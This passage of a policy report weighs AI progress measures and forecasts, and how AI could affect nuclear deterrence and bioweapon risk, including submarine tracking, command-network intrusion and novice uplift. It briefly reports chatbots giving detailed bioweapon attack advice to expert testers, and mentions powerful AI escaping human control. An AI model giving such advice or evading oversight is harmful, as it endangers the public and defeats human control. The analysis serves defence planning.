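Many responses are much quicker. A navy can change its patrol routes in weeks and some of its software in months, while even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. A ministry should therefore apply the inequality to each response separately, because it may have plenty of time to update a submarine's software but far too little to replace the submarine.

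### What the measurements of AI show

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it, which METR's researchers estimate. They then have the model try the tasks, most of which involve software, and fit a curve that gives its chance of success at each length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

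METR (2026) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

METR's January 2026 figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time closer to four months.

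These numbers depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models hadn't changed. The revision made the trend steeper. In March METR corrected its analysis, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Forecasts of the trend have also been unreliable. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they devote to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which they can't keep doing for long. Another group's median forecast was that in 2028 AI would be able to do seven-minute tasks without writing out its reasoning.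 In September 2026 the group reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that OpenAI's latest model can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, though the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure.

Small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the length of task AI can do. Over two years, a four-month doubling time would multiply task length by 64, and a seven-month doubling time would multiply it by about 11. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach tasks that take a person six months at the faster rate and about a month at the slower one. Over the twelve years of a typical weapon programme, the faster rate would multiply task length by about 69 billion and the slower one by about 1.6 million. Neither figure is useful for planning, so the trend can at best inform decisions about the next few years.

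Epoch AI, another research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024. AI progress on this index is fast but is not speeding up.

A ministry cannot infer from either measure how much better an army would fight. Armed forces often need far more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If a model's odds of success halved each time a task doubled in length (the actual rate varies between models), a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of four hours at 80 per cent and only about ten minutes at 99 per cent. The tests also have no enemy trying to deceive the model or jam its communications. And military advantage is relative,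 so if two rivals adopt the same improvement equally well, neither may gain an advantage.

### How much research AI already does

Both the fast forecasts and the fear of a sudden lead depend on AI accelerating AI research. AI companies publish some figures on this. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the research work.

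OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

AI can do a large share of research work without making research much faster. If writing code takes a third of a research team's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the team will work only one and a half times as fast, because the other two thirds still take as long. Deciding what to try and judging the results may be harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the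 engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

None of these figures shows a sustained doubling in the speed of AI research. Such a doubling should show up in Epoch's index, which has risen at roughly its usual pace. The index could miss an early acceleration because it can't include unreleased models and because each further point may be harder to gain. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is enough reason to keep checking.

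### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute give very different dates. The three members of the *AI 2027* team who signed the joint statement with their critics gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median years of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

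The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a demanding definition, since falling short in one occupation would delay the date. But the AI Futures group sets a higher standard by comparing AI with the best people, so the definitions probably don't explain most of the gap.

The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of that, or 40 per cent. In another 2026 report, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

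Pruet and colleagues think the dispute over dates matters less than people suppose. They say much of it has narrowed to whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, and security institutions change slowly compared with either. But the institute's panel shows that many informed people expect AGI to take more than ten years. The difference between two years and ten also affects what a ministry could do. In ten years it could use the Pentagon's five-year route twice, if that route worked, while in two it could change little except its software, tactics and existing equipment.

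The disagreement matters less for a submarine. A boat that enters service in the early 2040s will probably arrive after AGI on the AI Futures dates and before AGI on the institute's, but both sets of dates fall well before 2084.

### A century of progress in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine a case in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years would bring a century's worth of progress at the old pace, so in 2040 the science would be where planners had expected it to be in 2130. That is about fifty years beyond the level expected when the last Columbia submarine retires. The science would pass the level expected at retirement after 5.4 years, in mid-2035, about when the navy plans to buy the last of these submarines.

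Whether such sensors could actually find a submarine is a separate question. The arithmetic concerns the pace of science, and it requires AI to speed up every part of the work. Let f be the share of the work, measured by the time it takes today, that AI does ten times faster. If the rest stays at its old pace and the steps follow one another, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/10).

| Share of work that AI does ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Progress from 2030 to 2040 | Year that sensing reaches the level once expected for 2084 |
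|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 18 years | 2060 |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 36 years | 2045 |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53 years | 2040 |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 years | 2035 |

A navy could have a problem even if it rejects most of the premise. If just a tenth of the work stays slow, the century of progress shrinks to about fifty years. But even if half the work stays slow, sensing reaches the level once expected for 2084 while the newest boats still have more than twenty years left in service.

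Physics limits what faster research can achieve. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a magnetic sensor ten times as far away must pick up a signal a thousand times weaker. At some point, the sea's natural magnetic noise will drown it out. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors easier to use at sea. They add that nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

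Scientists would then have to test the sensors in different seas and seasons, against submarines trying to stay hidden, and manufacturers would have to build them in large numbers. The US Navy's next class of ocean surveillance ships, which will listen for submarines with towed arrays of underwater microphones, shows how slow such work can be. According to GAO, the expected delivery of the first ship slipped four years, to July 2031, between one budget request and the next. In January 2026 the functional design, which covers the ship's structure and the layout of its main systems, was about 20 per cent complete. A rival might build faster or use small drones instead of ships, but it would still need factories and sea trials.

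Still, AI has already moved some fields of science forward by decades. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares AI's results with what an analyst would have predicted ten or fifteen years earlier. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the structure of the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, predictions wouldn't have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, a gain that faster computers alone wouldn't have delivered until 2045. AI also proposed nearly 400,000 new stable materials, while scientists had been finding about 2,500 a year.

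Computers did nearly all the work in these cases, and they had a great deal of existing data to learn from. Laboratories would still have to make most of the proposed materials. A navy presumably has far fewer recordings of a rival's newest submarines than biologists have of proteins.

The Los Alamos researchers estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, because a computer can cheaply check whether a code-breaking method succeeds. Testing a submarine detector properly requires a submarine, so a tenfold acceleration is more plausible for code-breaking than for undersea sensing.

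Pruet and colleagues call this uneven progress "spiky AI", meaning AI with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. Planners may find it harder to deal with than steady improvement, because slow progress in one field does not mean progress will be slow in another.

### Questions only the AI companies can help answer

Pruet and colleagues list the technical questions whose answers would most help governments to plan.

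| What AI could change | What nobody yet knows |
|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When and how AI will speed up militarily important science; how far it will reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical, biological and other attacks; what would enable it to surpass people at strategy and negotiation |
| The resources behind national power | Whether computing power will become decisive; how far the computing available for running AI will shape growth and military advantage; how much computing and research each important capability will need; how the cost of training and running AI will change |
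| Knowledge of rivals | Whether AI can work out secrets from unprotected information; how well it will turn incomplete or deceptive data into useful options; how much it will shorten decisions in complex operations; whether it can make major discoveries inside a datacentre, with little for outsiders to see; how well it will predict and influence behaviour |

Pruet and colleagues say that expert opinion on AI ranges too widely to be helpful. Lasers and hypersonic missiles are also unpredictable, but people don't seriously argue about whether those weapons will let small groups undermine states, as they do about AI. Pruet and colleagues worry that uncertainty makes governments put off expensive changes, and that the resulting calm may be "a period of false stability".

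### Would planners recognise a warning?

The question about discoveries inside a datacentre matters most for warning time. SLDinfo's *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* notes in its commentary on the submarine case that planners expect advances in undersea sensing to need large, visible investments and research programmes. If AI did most of the research, a rival might show no sign of an advance until sea trials began, and the defender would lose the years of notice that scientific papers now provide.

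Code-breaking shows how useful such notice is. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could break the codes that protect most communications, if anyone could build one. The American standards agency announced a competition for replacement codes in 2015 and published the first standards in 2024. The defenders had thirty years from the first warning, and many organisations still haven't switched. If a government had made the discovery in secret, the defenders might not have known that they needed to start replacing their codes. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others described it openly.

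A government can also have a warning and not believe it. In autumn 1973 Israeli intelligence had extensive evidence that Egypt and Syria were massing troops. But its senior analysts assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, so they took the movements for an exercise. Israel ordered a general mobilisation only hours before the attack. It had called up some reservists that spring for an attack that never came, which made a second expensive alert harder to justify. One expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed described a "visceral belief gap" about AI, rather than a lack of information.

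The Los Alamos researchers want the American nuclear weapons laboratories to search for dangerous discoveries by running large numbers of AI agents on military problems. The search could reveal what a rival might find, but not whether the rival has found it. It would work only if American AI were about as good as the rival's, and it would produce new weapons that somebody could steal.

Pruet and colleagues also propose measuring how much AI output each country could sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computers in an emergency. Those figures would help planners identify which countries could surprise others. To find out whether the fast or slow view is right, planners would need to watch for events that the two views predict differently, such as these.

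| What planners could watch | Expected on the fast view | Expected on the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index over a full year | A rise well above 16 points | A rise of about 14 to 16 points, or less |
| Research projects lasting weeks that AI does alone | Outside scientists accept most of the results | Most still need human correction |
| Time from an AI-designed sensor to a successful field trial | Falls from years to months | Barely changes |
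| Time for new weapons to reach the forces | Falls well below ten years in many programmes | Stays above ten years in most |

The evidence could easily be mixed, with research accelerating while field trials and shipyards stay slow. A ministry that saw this should expect its first surprises in encryption and software. It might still have some years to protect its submarines if it started without waiting for the sea trials.

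## Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon explains why this matters so much in the collection that RAND and Perry World House published in September 2025. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities, so size and wealth mattered a great deal. Now even North Korea, with a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, can make invading it too dangerous to attempt.

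Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, AI could make the United States or China ten times richer without letting that country dictate to the other.

A state with a large lead in AI would therefore need a way to escape retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three in their 2025 essay *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. The state could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires back.

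### What an attacker would have to destroy

Nuclear missiles in silos sit in known places, behind so much concrete and steel that a warhead has to land almost on top of them to destroy them. Submarines and mobile launchers (large lorries that carry missiles) survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, while Britain depends entirely on submarines. All these forces need command links that survive an attack long enough to deliver a launch order.

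Silos are probably the easiest of these targets. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how much more accurate missiles have become since the Cold War. A government that expects to lose its silos can fire their missiles while the attack is still on its way, a practice known as launch on warning. To prevent this, the attacker must strike very quickly or confuse the warning system. Pimpale says missiles fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

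Hidden weapons are harder, because the attacker has to find nearly all of them at the same time. Take a defender with 100 hidden warheads and an attacker that destroys each one with 95 per cent probability. The attacker leaves 100 × 0.05 = 5 warheads on average. If the fate of one warhead has no bearing on the fate of the others, the chance of leaving none is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance of leaving none rises to about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of leaving none, the attacker has to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

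The assumption of independence matters a lot. Warheads travel in groups, and all of them may depend on the same order to fire. The next table keeps the 100 warheads and the 95 per cent figure but changes what the warheads share.

| What the warheads share | Average number the defender can still use | Chance that it can use none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each is hidden separately | 5 | 0.6% |
| Command links, with a 30% chance that the attack cuts them all | 3.5 | 30% |
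| Five submarines, with 20 warheads on each | 5 | 77% |
| The same five submarines, with a 10% chance that the defender has fooled the tracking system | 9.5 | 70% |

A possible break in the command links changes the average only modestly, but it makes a completely successful attack about fifty times as likely. Putting the warheads on five submarines doesn't change the average, but the attacker needs only five successes instead of a hundred. In the last row, a fooled tracking system finds each submarine only half the time, so a shared failure can also ruin the attack.

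Planners who want a nuclear force to survive an attack should look for weaknesses its weapons share before they count warheads. Britain, for example, has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea, so a rival that could reliably track one or two of them would threaten most of its deterrent.

### Finding submarines

AI could help a navy find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Sonar can pick up a submarine's sound, magnetic detectors its steel hull, and radar satellites the slight wake it leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that reliable AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to locate and stalk missile submarines on patrol. Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, thinks AI, sensor networks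 and drones are already eroding the submarine's advantage.

The sea is the main obstacle to detecting submarines. Water blocks radar and most light. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it. Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the oceans are also getting noisier as shipping increases, while submarines are getting quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

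Even a good sensor covers very little ocean. A drone that could detect a quiet submarine from five kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so it would take about 640,000 drones to watch 50 million square kilometres. Software that doubled the drone's range would cut the number to 160,000. An attacker could avoid much of this search by detecting each submarine as it left port, but the defender can sweep those waters with its own sensors and patrols, and has the advantage of operating close to home.

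Pimpale is more confident in satellites. He says the United States plans to launch the first of a group of radar satellites in 2028, and he would add satellites that fire laser pulses, which he says can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. That depth seems optimistic. The clearest ocean water absorbs or scatters about 2 per cent of blue-green light per metre, so only about 0.03 per cent of a pulse would survive the 400 metres down and back, even if the submarine reflected all the light that hit it. In murkier water that removes 10 per cent per metre, less than a billionth of a billionth would survive. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only briefly and that the attacker would need drones to keep track of them.

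A defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in protected waters near its coast. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States and Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy could follow.

The most recent research suggests that submarines will remain hard to detect. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) offers a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement is incremental. Stefanick (2025) expects measures that protect submarines to improve faster than threats to them, keeping submarines reliable for at least twenty years. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) were much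 gloomier in *Transparent Oceans*, warning that the task of countering new detection technology "may be insuperable".

Stefanick's twenty years end in about 2045, when the newest American missile submarines will still have nearly four decades of service left. His conclusion also may not hold equally for every navy. Cote (2019) points out that submarines' vulnerability depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines have a similar problem today because island chains lie between their ports and the open Pacific.

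### Tracking mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because much of the work is recognising patterns in images. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train the software on.

The attacker can bombard the whole area a launcher could have reached since the last sighting, so it doesn't need the launcher's exact position. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour. If a warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 45 warheads. If tracking cuts the time since the last sighting to ten minutes, five warheads may be enough, and the attack starts to look practical.

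The defender can reverse some of this without advanced technology. Doubling a launcher's speed raises the number from 5 to about 20, because the area grows with the square of the speed. Crews can also hide under bridges or netting, send fewer radio signals and build decoys. In a crisis, a government could attack the satellites, though its rival might well take that as the start of a war.

The 1991 Gulf War also suggests caution about an attacker's chances of finding mobile missile launchers. Coalition aircraft searched for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's review afterwards couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any. But the coalition had no AI to sort its images and far fewer satellites than exist now, and it relied on tired human crews to look for launchers in real time. The search is therefore better evidence of how easily a launcher can hide than of what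 software can now find.

Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its software. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. More worryingly, he argues that an attacker could improve its analysis of pictures it already collects without building anything new, so the defender might not know it needed to respond.

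### Disabling command systems

An attacker might not have to destroy a submarine if it could block the order to fire. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts or break into the networks between them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the danger of intrusion could grow as governments replace analogue equipment with digital systems.

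Some of these systems would be very hard to destroy. China, Russia and the United States have bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock, where even a direct nuclear hit might not reach them. Governments also keep several separate networks, so an attacker would need to disable all of them at once. Fearon thinks governments could isolate their networks much more strictly and use printed tables of random codes, which an intruder can't steal from a computer. He adds that any loss of communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications were restored.

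Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without an order from the capital. A British submarine carries a letter of last resort from the prime minister, for the commander to open if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

Still, outsiders may have the least reason to be confident about this route. An attacker can't fully rehearse an intrusion on the real network, because the defender might detect the rehearsal and treat it as the start of a nuclear attack. Researchers without access to the network can't test the intrusion either. Pimpale, who is much more worried about AI than Fearon is, thinks an attacker is unlikely to take outright control of a launch system but might delay or confuse it. A delay could be enough to prevent retaliation in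 a war that lasts half an hour.

### Stopping the surviving missiles

Missile defence would reduce the number of weapons an attacker has to find. If a first strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one that survives, then each warhead has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 per cent without defences to 37 per cent with them. Those are still poor odds for a government whose cities are at stake.

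Missile defences would have to track hundreds of objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. AI could predict their paths and help tell real warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, which the other side has strong reasons to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

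Cost has usually favoured the side that fires the missiles. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more missile with the price of stopping it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

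However, the example assumes that AI will cut the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while Pimpale predicts that AI will cut military hardware costs by about ten times. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. An interceptor in low orbit also spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world. If one in a hundred is in position when the missiles launch, the defence needs a hundred more interceptors for each extra missile launched from the same area. Even at $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $10 million to stop a $1 million missile.

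A rival could also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into its adversary's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

### Would AI make the attack affordable?

Pimpale concedes that each of these tasks has been too difficult until now, but argues that the main obstacle was cost. He argues that by the mid-2030s a country with an AI lead could pay for all of them at once, while its rival would still pay as much as before for each new silo or submarine.

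Pimpale bases the savings partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and 31 to 51 per cent on making and delivering their products. If AI eliminated the first two costs entirely, the total would fall to between a third and a half of its present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut the cost of manufacture and delivery by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that suppliers' engineering costs would fall too, which would account for part of that cut. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

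The argument also holds only if the lead lasts for the years it takes to build satellites and interceptors in large numbers. A very rapid acceleration in AI could make the gap too wide for a rival to close. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, but they expect military adoption to be slow even then.

Even if the attacker built everything it needed, its leader would still have to believe that it all worked. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an attack with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably wonder how the officials knew that China hadn't fooled the system.

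Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence depends largely on how much retaliation a leader would accept. Many academics hold that a strike that destroys 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal is useless, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The US government, however, has long seen a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, a position known as damage limitation. AI might still matter a great deal to planners who think this way, even if it could never guarantee a "splendid first strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a leader less reluctant to use them.

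But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy thinks that ethics, public opinion and the fear of another war held it back. An American president today would have the same reasons for restraint and would also face an enemy with hundreds of warheads.

On present evidence, the sceptics (Fearon, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani) have the stronger argument about a splendid first strike. Pimpale has identified a plausible way for the cost of attacking to fall, but it would not give a leader the near-certainty that such an attack requires. The sceptics' case is weaker against the claim that AI could give a country a partial advantage, especially over one with few submarines or poorly protected communications.

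### Other ways deterrence could fail

Even if submarines stay hidden, deterrence can fail for other reasons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by the Los Alamos researchers, distinguishes four dangers.

Fearon and Pimpale disagree about the danger that a breakthrough might prevent the United States from responding to an attack. Because nuclear forces take a long time to modify, the Los Alamos researchers propose preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed. They admit that these preparations could start an arms race.

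Another danger is that the victim can't tell who attacked. Satellites that detect launches and nuclear forensics make it very hard to carry out an anonymous nuclear attack, but AI might help attackers create hard-to-trace weapons or spread false evidence about who used them.

AI could also make a crisis escalate in unfamiliar ways. The Los Alamos researchers worry that an AI-enabled operation below the level of open war might turn a minor dispute into a major one without the usual intermediate steps. Governments haven't settled whether the AI companies that support a war effort are lawful targets. If machines do most of the fighting, leaders may also be more willing to go to war.

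Finally, threats might not deter a powerful AI outside human control, because it has no cities to lose and might not value anything that retaliation could destroy. The Los Alamos researchers see no clear way to deter such systems, so they propose monitoring for them and preparing dedicated teams to respond.

Fearon's confidence about submarines and missile defence applies only to the danger that the victim cannot respond. He thinks AI's more serious threats are weapons of mass destruction held by small groups and propaganda that destroys social trust, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves.

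### When fear is enough

In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close anyone really is to AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

One response to such worries is to rely more on launch on warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide. If a country gets one serious false alarm every ten years and recognises 99 per cent of them in time, it has a 1 per cent chance per decade of launching by mistake. If haste reduces the 99 per cent to 90, the chance rises to 10 per cent. Governments might also let launcher crews fire without waiting for orders, which protects against broken communications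 but adds more people who could make the mistake. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are particularly concerned about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. (Whether a machine should take part in a launch decision is a separate question.)

Another response is to build more weapons. A government that wants 20 warheads to survive needs 100 if it expects to lose 80 per cent of them. If AI leads it to expect a loss of 95 per cent, it needs 400, and at 99 per cent it needs 2,000. Its rival sees the arsenal grow but not the reason, and may build more in turn. This has happened before on a smaller scale. Fearon says that Russian concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to weapons such as Poseidon, although the United States has never had defences that could stop a large Russian attack.

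The most dangerous response is to attack before the rival gains its advantage. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that if AGI threatens states' nuclear deterrents, those states will take high-risk steps to preserve them. A state might target AI datacentres, as in the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, or satellites and missile forces. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they saw the alternative as intolerable.

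But he also points out that deterrence usually works, and that the AI race will cause a war only if AI gives a government a reason to attack and that government decides that attacking is better than waiting. China might prefer to let the United States get to AGI first and then steal or copy the results.

Mueller proposes discouraging a preventive attack by making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, or making peace more attractive. These aims can conflict. For example, a country can't both hide its AI projects and open them to inspection. He favours measures that serve one aim with little harm to the others, such as backup systems and better ways of tracing attackers. The nearest equivalents for nuclear forces are probably quieter submarines and sturdier communications, which help a country to retaliate without making it much better at striking first. Space-based interceptors do more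 harm to the other aims, because a rival can't be sure that their owner will use them only in defence.

### What would settle the dispute

A government could test whether AI can track submarines by setting its best AI and sensors against its own fleet. A single detection would prove little, so the searchers would have to follow several boats for weeks, in different seas, while the crews used decoys and tried to escape. A similar exercise on land could measure how long software keeps track of a mobile launcher and how often it mistakes a decoy for a real one. Neither test would show how well these systems work against a rival's equipment, but repeated failure against a country's own forces would be a strong reason to doubt that they could track a rival's.

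Governments would almost certainly keep the results secret, because publishing them would help the other side. A navy that can track its rival's submarines wants the rival to keep using them in the same way. If a navy discovers a weakness in its own fleet, it will want to fix it quietly and will have to look confident in the meantime. Stefanick notes that nations with missile submarines need to convince their adversaries that the boats would survive. Public assurances that the submarines are safe are therefore weak evidence that they are, and so is the lack of any announcement that someone has found them.

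Outsiders can still check some of the claims. If Pimpale is right about costs, commercial satellites and rockets should become much cheaper before the mid-2030s, and anyone can count the satellites and interceptors that a country launches. Outsiders would have no similar way to detect better analysis of existing pictures or a hidden flaw in a command network. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to start reviewing their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit. This is sensible on either view, because a government can inspect its own command network far more thoroughly than any attacker can.

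## AI and the design of biological weapons

Fearon is among those concerned about small groups with weapons of mass destruction. Much of this concern is about biological weapons, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker first exposes.

People often merge two claims about AI and biological weapons. One is that AI will let novices make agents that experts already know how to make. Mitre calls such an AI a "malicious mentor". The other is that AI will let experts design agents that don't exist in nature.

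AI that helps novices would mainly increase the number of possible attackers, while AI that helps experts might leave that number small but lead to an agent that existing vaccines and tests don't cover. A ministry could expect one kind of help without the other, and it would prepare differently for each.

### From intention to use

Someone who wants to use a biological weapon has to plan an attack, obtain materials, make the agent, produce enough of it and release it. Failure at any stage would stop the attack, and AI could help much more at some stages than at others.

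| Stage | How AI could matter | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | More people might try if they expect AI to help | Most people have no wish to |
| Planning | Explains and combines published science | Refusals, and wrong answers that the user can't recognise |
| Obtaining materials | Helps to organise purchases and outside work | Suppliers' checks on customers and orders |
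| Laboratory work | Helps to diagnose failures and to run robots | Equipment, time and manual skill |
| Production and release | Helps with planning | Difficulty of testing, and the risk of an accident or discovery |

There is plenty of evidence that AI can help people plan biological attacks. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given detailed answers about attacks. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

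AI's effect on intention is harder to study. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the biological expertise, and AI might narrow that gap.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people attempt an attack in a decade and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to about 1.4 per cent. If AI helped that much and fifty people tried because they had heard it could help, the chance would be about 7 per cent. A laboratory experiment can measure how much AI helps each person, but not how many people will try.

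### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as web search. The best evidence on uplift for novices comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

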